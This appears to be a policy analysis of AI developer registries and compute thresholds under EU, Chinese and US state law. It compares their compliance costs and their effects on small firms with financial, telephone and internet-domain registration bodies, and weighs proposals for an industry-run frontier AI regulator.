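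A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't dangerous despite the computing used to train it, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. This helps a small company whose model is large but unremarkable. But to produce the evidence, the company has to pay for many of the tests it hoped to avoid.

Below 10^25 FLOP the duties are mostly documentation, and open-source models are exempt from some of it. Companies that adapt others' models are fairly well protected from these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a 10^25 FLOP model, that threshold is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

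Companies that make AI applications face a different register. McKernon and colleagues' 2024 review of existing registers describes an EU database of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The database is a fairly light contact directory, but it is part of a much more extensive set of rules.

The best sign that the EU threshold burdens smaller developers is that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the load on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who is not an industry lobbyist, also supported revising it. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. None of this measures what the rules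 cost or shows that anyone abandoned a model because of them. Governments also like to protect national companies, whether or not the burden is heavy.

### China

China has the oldest and broadest of these registers. It began with rules announced in 2021 for algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies had to file basic information and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Later rules added tools that generate images, voices and text, including chatbots. Small companies are not exempt, because their chatbots can influence opinion too. The rules on generative AI apply only to companies that offer their service to the Chinese public.

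In China, filing works as licensing for a public chatbot because the provider must complete it before launch. A 2024 technical standard required acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions. McKernon and colleagues think the register's main purpose is to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. Much of what a developer pays for is therefore testing for forbidden content.

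Companies that build on a model someone else has already filed can register with a provincial office instead of going through the full national procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. Another 105 services registered through provincial offices in 2024. These counts suggest that the register doesn't admit only the largest companies, but they leave out applicants who failed or gave up. Provincial registration also limits a small company to models already on the list, much as an American startup might one day have to build on models SAFA had certified.

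### What the estimates say

The most detailed official estimate of what an AI law costs dates from 2021. The European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to produce it for the AI Act. They estimated the hours each requirement would take and multiplied them by a wage. On that basis, the Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on the requirements for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost.

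The fixed costs are harder on a small company. The study estimated that a firm without a quality-management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. For a firm with revenue of €10 million, the setup alone would cost 2 to 3 percent of a year's sales.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to argue that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It estimated that a €10 million business with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Researchers behind the original study replied that the Center had applied a 17 percent overhead far too widely, since that figure was a worst case for firms that did none of this work already. They were probably right about the total, but the figure for the small firm is more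 plausible because it is close to the study's own setup cost plus a year of maintenance.

Both estimates concern products such as hiring software. They don't cover the cost of testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and there is little evidence on what frontier duties cost. Running standard tests can be cheap. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton reported in 2025 that they had spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests of AI agents, or about $4,400 a model. This was academic work, and the figure covers only the use of the models. Tests for dangerous abilities also need specialists who know how to question a model, and sometimes volunteers who attempt a task with and without its help. These people cost far more than the computing.

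Frontier safety audits barely have a market price yet. Illinois won't require them until 2028, although six companies are looking for auditors now under the White House accord.

### Three developers

The next table uses invented round numbers for the frontier duties, so it can show proportions but not actual costs. The light duties are the seven facts and a plan for reporting incidents. They might take 200 hours of staff time at $150 an hour and $20,000 in legal advice, for a total of $50,000 a year. The full duties are a framework, regular risk reports and an annual audit. Five employees at $300,000 each, a $1 million audit and $500,000 of tests would cost $3 million a year. The third cost is the European study's estimate for setting up a quality system, with euros treated as dollars.

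| | Company adapting open models | Startup training a frontier model | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Annual training budget | $1 million | $150 million | $5 billion |
| Light duties, share of revenue | 1% | 0.05% | under 0.001% |
| Quality system, share of revenue | 3.9–6.6% | 0.2–0.3% | under 0.002% |
| Full duties, share of revenue | 60% | 3% | 0.015% |
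| Full duties, share of training budget | 300% | 2% | 0.06% |
| What the three US states require | nothing | light duties | full duties |

The full duties would put the first company out of business, inconvenience the second, and barely affect the third. Under the state laws, the cost falls on the company that can most easily pay it. A developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.6 percent of its revenue on the full duties, so the threshold is unlikely to deter developers from growing.

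Defenders of regulation can fairly say that compliance costs little compared with training a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A developer that can raise $140 million for computing can probably raise another $3 million for compliance. If it can't compete with Google, the price of computing is a much better explanation than the cost of compliance.

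Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules can even speed up innovation, because companies delay when they don't know what the law will demand. He points to companies that say good governance has streamlined their work, and to a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence that regulation doesn't cripple whole industries, but weaker evidence about new entrants, since a small average effect can hide a large one on the smallest firms.

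Compliance can also be a large expense relative to training for developers with small budgets. At the same chip price, a model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold needs about $14 million of computing, so the $3 million cost of the full duties would add more than a fifth. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. The full duties would have cost over half that amount. If a company spends $20,000 retraining an open model, even the light duties would cost two and a half times as much as the training.

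A company that sells access to its model can add the cost of compliance to the price, but an open-weight developer that gives its model away has to find the money elsewhere. None of the three state laws exempts a model just for being open-weight. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing its weights.

### More models over the line

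These proportions get worse over time if the threshold stays fixed, because computing gets cheaper and legal fees don't. When EU legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, that was roughly the computing used to train GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached 10^26. The California analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computing in 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that is right, the largest models are now near 10^27 FLOP, and the EU threshold covers models trained with as little as a hundredth of that computing.

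In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would be covered by compute thresholds. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90 percent confidence in each range. They extrapolated from past growth in training spending and in the size of the largest training runs. They expected each year to add more models than the year before.

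Counts from 2026 give only a rough check. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, cited data from the research group Epoch AI showing 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP. In May, the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, relying on another outlet's account. The number is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the lists probably use different definitions. Epoch's own count had already passed 30 by mid-2025, so the higher figure is better, though it may still be too low.

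Starting from 30 in May 2026, the number would have to grow by about 28 a year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range and about 104 a year to reach the top. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU line within months, which is consistent with growth at or above the lower rate. The range is even harder to check at 10^26 FLOP, the line that matters in New York, because leading companies often don't publish their total training compute.

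The number of new developers over the threshold can be smaller than the number of new models, because one large laboratory can put several models over it in a year. That laboratory also has to build its compliance department only once. Some of the new developers will be smaller, though, and their duties depend on where they are. In the American states, a startup that passes 10^26 FLOP only has to publish its seven facts, while in the EU one that passes 10^25 takes on the main duties whatever its revenue. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, a steady 14 to 16 new models passed it each year.

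If the price of computing fell by a quarter every year, the $14 million needed for a 10^25 FLOP model would drop to about $4.4 million in four years, and a $3 million compliance bill would rise from about a fifth of the computing cost to about two-thirds. More companies could then afford to train such a model, so more would face high compliance costs relative to their computing costs. Better algorithms could keep some developers below the regulatory threshold by reducing the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. The most exposed company is a startup that competes by training large models with a small staff, and the compliance burden would affect it in Europe years before it did in New York.

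## What decides whether a registry keeps small firms out

Stockbrokers, audit firms, telephone makers, text senders and voice carriers have all had to register or get approval, and small firms fared much better under some of these systems than others. The table compares them with New York's new register of AI developers and the planned SAFA. The systems differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can suggest which features matter but can't prove it.

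| Gate | Who runs it | Does it block sales? | Fees | Appeal | Supervisor | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Committees mostly of market makers | Yes | Not at issue | Up to the SEC, but only after a decision | SEC, which mostly deferred | Delays and special conditions for SOES firms |
| FINRA today | Staff, under a board with an outside majority | Yes | Rise with size | FINRA council, SEC, court | SEC | 96 to 172 firms join a year; total falling, probably not because of fees |
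| PCAOB | Board appointed by the SEC | Yes | $500 for small firms | SEC, then court | SEC | Over 600 small auditors left; new ones kept entering |
| AT&T's connecting device | The dominant supplier | Yes, without the device | Fell only on rivals' products | Complaint to the FCC | FCC, slow to act | Extra cost, though dozens of startups entered |
| ACTA | Industry council with four kinds of member | Only until the maker files | Flat, $995 a product | FCC, which decides afresh | FCC | No known exclusion, in a shrinking market |
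| The Campaign Registry | A company that also sells messaging | Nearly | Flat, with a low-volume rate | None listed for rejected campaigns | None | Small bills; complaints but no counts |
| STI-GA | Industry board with small-carrier seats | Blocks call signing | By revenue, minimum $450 | Board, then FCC, for revoked tokens | FCC, whose authority STI-GA disputes | One rule shut out some small carriers for over a year |
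| New York's RAISE Act | State office | Only if a large developer doesn't file | Large developers share the cost | Hearing before a penalty | State government | No registration below $500 million in revenue |
| SAFA as planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Only if hosts or customers insist | Not announced | Not announced | None | Unknown |

How much the operator gets to judge explains exclusion better than who runs the registry. The largest exodus of small firms happened under the PCAOB, which no incumbent controlled, while the telephone industry has run ACTA for 25 years without any known exclusion. ACTA can't reject a telephone it dislikes, but the NASD's committees could hold up a broker over the kind of trading it planned.

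### Who sets the threshold

A developer below the threshold doesn't have to register, so the power to move the threshold may help an incumbent more than any single rule. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes giving that power to the supervising agency, because the threshold determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer also argues, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), that members shouldn't control the threshold, since an AI body might start with only a handful of laboratories.

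Incumbents could misuse the threshold by setting it low, so that smaller rivals have to pay for tests, or high, so that a growing rival has no vote until the rules are finished. The telephone and California rules avoid this because the FCC and the legislature decide who is covered, but SAFA would write its own benchmarks.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, because a fixed model threshold eventually covers smaller firms. New York's revenue test partly takes this approach. A company test is easier on startups, but it can miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

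### Flat or proportional fees

Suppose an AI body costs $50 million a year and has ten members with combined revenue of $100 billion. Their revenues (all invented) are $40 billion, $25 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion, $1.5 billion, $400 million, $80 million and $20 million. The table shows what five of them would pay.

| Firm's revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue, exempt below $500 million |
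|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $5 million (0.01%) | $20 million (0.05%) | $20.1 million (0.05%) |
| $1.5 billion | $5 million (0.33%) | $750,000 (0.05%) | $754,000 (0.05%) |
| $400 million | $5 million (1.25%) | $200,000 (0.05%) | nothing |
| $80 million | $5 million (6.25%) | $40,000 (0.05%) | nothing |
| $20 million | $5 million (25%) | $10,000 (0.05%) | nothing |

Splitting the registry's cost equally would take a quarter of the smallest firm's revenue. Exempting the three smallest firms would cost the largest firm only about $100,000 more than charging every firm the same percentage of revenue. But with the exemption, a firm would suddenly owe about $251,000 when its revenue reached $500 million. Charging only for revenue above $500 million would remove that jump and raise the rate slightly, to 0.052 percent.

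Under proportional fees, the three largest firms would supply $40 million of the $50 million, so the body might hesitate to offend them. The accountants' association cut off its own oversight board's funding after a decision it disliked.

### A test of fee relief: new internet domains

Fee discounts are an obvious way to help small applicants, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, has tried them twice. ICANN decides who may run a new top-level domain, the last part of an internet address, such as .com. In 2009 its committee of governments warned that a single application fee would favor applicants from rich countries. In 2012 ICANN charged a standard fee of $185,000 but reduced it to $47,000 for applicants that served the public interest and could show financial need.

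Hardly anyone applied for ICANN's discount. ICANN's *A History of Applicant Support in the 2012 Round* records three requests and one approval, for the foundation behind .kids. IBTimes UK's *Icann Reveals 1,930 Top-level Domain Name Applications* gives the total number of applications for top-level domains as 1,930. The Centre for Internet & Society found that ICANN awarded $135,000 of the $2 million it had set aside for support.

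ICANN's committees later identified several reasons. Applicants had only three months between the launch and the deadline, and ICANN had advertised the discount mainly on its website and social media. The fee was only part of the cost, since an applicant still needed lawyers, consultants and the means to run a registry.

The rules against cheating may have done more damage. An applicant that asked for the discount and didn't qualify lost its whole application, with no appeal. Murphy (2013), in *Two more gTLD bids kicked out of the program*, reports that this happened to both of the refused applicants, who got their $47,000 back. An organization with a 70 percent chance of qualifying ran a 30 percent risk of losing its chance at the domain by asking for the discount, so it was better off borrowing the full fee if it could.

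For the 2026 round, the base fee to apply for a new top-level domain rose to $227,000, according to Domain Incite. ICANN offered discounts of 75 to 85 percent to nonprofits worldwide and to small businesses in poorer countries, leaving them to pay about $34,000 to $57,000. A policy group had also recommended earlier publicity, help with legal and application-writing costs, and letting applicants who didn't qualify for the discount pay the rest of the fee and continue.

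ICANN's second attempt went better, though slowly. In August 2025 its government and user committees complained in a joint letter that fewer than 20 qualified applications had come in, according to CircleID's *New gTLD Program’s Credibility Questioned Amid Weak Global Uptake*. ICANN added money in March 2026 (CADE's *ICANN allocates additional funding to support applicants in 2026 domain name expansion* (2026)). By the close, ICANN (2026) had approved 56 of 78 submitted applications and found only three ineligible. Another 99 organizations had started the process without submitting anything, and 15 submitted applications were still incomplete at the deadline. In total, 114 applicants stopped partway, though some were probably only exploring the option.

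Approvals for the 85% discount on gTLD fees varied widely by region. Murphy (2026), in *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees*, reports one approval from Latin America and the Caribbean and 14 from North America. These figures may understate the program's reach in Latin America. An approved applicant with a Brazilian co-founder commented below the article that the team had incorporated in the United States for legal certainty and easier fundraising.

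Too much changed in 14 years to say why approvals rose from one to 56. Still, an AI body that offered only a discount would repeat the 2012 program. Startups would also need time, help with the paperwork and a guarantee that they won't lose their place by asking for a discount.

### Published criteria, deadlines and sales during an appeal

Published criteria let a small firm find out, before it spends money, whether it will pass. Telephone makers can do this, but brokers under the NASD's vague ban on excessive trading couldn't. An AI registry has to keep its test questions secret, but it can publish the procedure, the pass mark and the reasons for a refusal.

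Applicants need a remedy when the body misses a decision deadline, such as the FINRA applicant's right to go to the board. A stricter rule would approve the application automatically, but few people would want that for a model that might help make a weapon. Refunding the fee would be safer, though it wouldn't repay a startup for months of lost sales.

Selling during an appeal is harder to arrange. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, suggests that the law should settle in advance whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals. For a closed model, the safeguards could be a limited number of customers and close monitoring. Temporary release can't work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies if the developer loses.

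Even a good appeal may come too late to save a firm's reputation. Two brokerages and a former chief executive sued FINRA in April 2026, arguing that its public complaint alone can cut a firm off from the market before any SEC review (Shumaker, *FINRA Under Fire*, 2026). That is only an allegation, but Hydrolevel did lose sales because of a single letter about its boiler part. Keeping accusations confidential until someone neutral has reviewed them would protect a startup better than another layer of appeal.

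### What the Constitution adds

Federal courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give a private body, and those limits affect when an appeal has to happen. After the Alpine ruling, FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that a district judge dismissed most of the broader challenge by Alpine and another broker in April 2026.

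Appeals courts disagree about how much government supervision a private regulator needs. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to police safety and doping in horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Sixth Circuit upheld it in December 2025 because the FTC has the final say over rules and enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit reissued its contrary ruling on June 11, 2026, objecting that the authority can investigate, levy fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so" (quoted in TDN, *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*). It also held that review afterwards doesn't make the authority subordinate (National HBPA, *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time*, an account from the side that won).

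If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, a federal AI body would need an agency's agreement before it could fine a developer or suspend a model. That would help companies already selling models. A new applicant would still have to stay off the market while it waited, like a broker that FINRA won't admit, and an extra government review could lengthen the wait.

Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without officers appointed as the Constitution requires. He wrote the paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against regulation. The courts haven't accepted his argument, but if they did, Congress would have to choose between a government agency and a body without legal force.

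None of these limits would protect a developer from SAFA as planned, because no law gives SAFA any power.

### Votes, separate jobs and secrets

Small members need voting seats, and those seats have to represent the kinds of firms the rules affect. FINRA and STI-GA both reserve seats for small firms, yet STI-GA's board wrote a rule that many small internet-telephone companies couldn't meet. A seat for "startups" on an AI board might go to a well-funded company training its own models, whose interests differ from those of an open-weight developer or a firm adapting someone else's model.

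Independent board members can stop rivals from voting a newcomer out. Thomas counts 12 public and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. But Nguyen and colleagues worry about "composition drift," in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. The departures under the PCAOB also suggest that independence doesn't make compliance cheaper.

Separating rule-writing, testing and judging reduces the damage any one competitor can do. The telephone rules already keep these jobs apart. Nguyen and colleagues would also separate the jobs financially, so that no AI company's money funded the definitions of "safe" and "tested." Industry would pay for shared testing tools, which could help startups a lot by letting them run the same tests as a large laboratory without building their own.

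An applicant also has to trust the body with its secrets. STI-GA's rules keep carriers' revenue figures from its members, but The Campaign Registry belongs to a company that competes with some of its customers. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists carefully limited information sharing among the features that make self-regulation credible. For an AI body, this should at least mean that nobody on loan from a member company can open an applicant's file or learn when its model will be released.

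### Supervision

A supervisor helps small firms only if it uses its power. The FCC did this for small voice carriers, but for years the SEC did not do it for small brokers. Frazier draws a different lesson from the brokers' history. After Congress strengthened the SEC's control in 1975, approval requirements and procedures accumulated until the private body worked much like a government one. He thinks the same would happen to a powerful AI body. The added delay would be hardest on startups, even if the supervision was meant to protect them.

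Hoefer proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years, so that lawmakers would have to vote on it again and could ask whether it had become a cartel. They would need figures on waiting times, withdrawals and refusals, broken down by firm size. ICANN publishes how many organizations started its support process and gave up, but The Campaign Registry publishes no comparable count.

### Thomas's supervised body

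Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate and former technology startup employee, has published the most detailed design for an industry-run registry. Developers with models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP would have to join an industry body, and a government agency would approve its rules and budget. He wants the definition of a developer to include startups developing new models so that they are represented.

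In April, Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) proposed one board seat for each member firm. By July he preferred elected industry seats, partly because elections make it harder for one company to push rules that favor itself. Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three, and a new independent would need majority support from both groups. He doesn't say how members' votes would be counted. Several startups together could have a real say if each firm had one vote, but a startup would have little influence if votes were weighted by size.

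The registry's money would come from a levy on computing providers, who would pass it on to their customers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a $50 million budget would need a levy of 0.025 percent, or $2,500 for a startup that spent $10 million. The levy would be cheap and would reduce any one developer's control over the budget. But Google runs its models on its own machines, so if the levy applied only to computing that one company sells to another, startups would pay it while Google's own models would be exempt.

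Thomas's treatment of open-weight models is more worrying for small companies. Nobody could deploy an open-weight model unless it was on the supervisor's register of cleared models. Models would be tested at public expense, so a startup wouldn't have to pay to test one it had downloaded. But whoever submitted a model that failed would pay for the retest. The startup would also have to attest, under penalty, that its fine-tuning hadn't made the model more dangerous, which it could hardly know without running tests.

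Thomas argues that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. This is true of the largest models, but the argument is weaker at his own threshold, where training is far cheaper, and it doesn't apply to a company that only adapts an open model. His interim plan, a voluntary body that the president could sponsor before Congress acts, is also risky for entrants. He expects the developers that join to gain a first-mover advantage in setting norms that would probably last.

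### Several bodies, opt-in certifiers or a government agency

Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes several specialized private bodies that would test models and could issue provisional certificates. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. A federal agency would have to make any decision that kept a developer off the market, or promptly review it before it took effect.

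This would suit a startup with a narrow product, because a model built for a single use could skip irrelevant tests. A company with minor failings could get a temporary certificate and time to fix them. A small developer of a general-purpose model might be worse off, because it could face three or four bodies, each with its own forms, fees and queue, and would have to wait for the slowest before launching.

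Ball's design is voluntary. A government commission would license private certifiers, and a developer that passed a certifier's yearly audits would gain protection from most lawsuits over harm done by people misusing its models. Developers could choose among certifiers, and Ball imagines some that specialize in startups or open-weight models. A startup that couldn't afford certification could still sell its models, as it can now.

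Large developers would probably join first, because the protection would be worth most to companies with a lot to lose in court. Certified companies might then win business from cautious customers, and the voluntary certificate would work like a required one. Joining also carries a risk. If the commission revoked a certifier's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, including startups that had been careful themselves.

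A government agency could also handle registration entirely, so that startups wouldn't depend on a body that their competitors fund and help govern. Thomas accepts that Congress could give an agency the money, speed and expert staff he wants for a private body. He doubts that it would, because Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants make the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers earn. An understaffed agency would probably be slow to register models.

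### What protecting small firms costs

Exempting small developers may leave dangerous models untested. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so companies of almost any size could soon have it. The registry could instead test any model that shows signs of a dangerous ability and charge the developer nothing. If a specialist test cost $500,000 (an invented figure) and ten small developers a year needed one, the tests would cost $5 million, a tenth of the $50 million budget in the fee example. Developers would still have to pay to fix whatever the tests found.

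Strong appeal rights can also hurt the firms they are meant to protect. They slow every decision, and if competitors can appeal, an incumbent could delay a startup's launch by contesting its approval. Letting only a model's developer appeal decisions about that model would prevent this, and anyone could still object to the general criteria, as they can under the telephone rules. The public would then depend on the supervisor to notice approvals that were too lenient.

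Rival certifiers might win customers by being easy to satisfy. Ball's answer is the revocation rule, which gives developers a reason to avoid a careless certifier. Thomas objects that the threat is weak in a specialized body with few members, because members face less pressure from other developers to keep standards up. He would require each body to have a minimum number of members, which would rule out the smallest of the niche certifiers that Ball thinks might serve startups. Lax certification would hurt careful startups as well as the public, since customers would soon discount an easy certifier's certificates, leaving startups that chose it for its low price with a certificate of little value.
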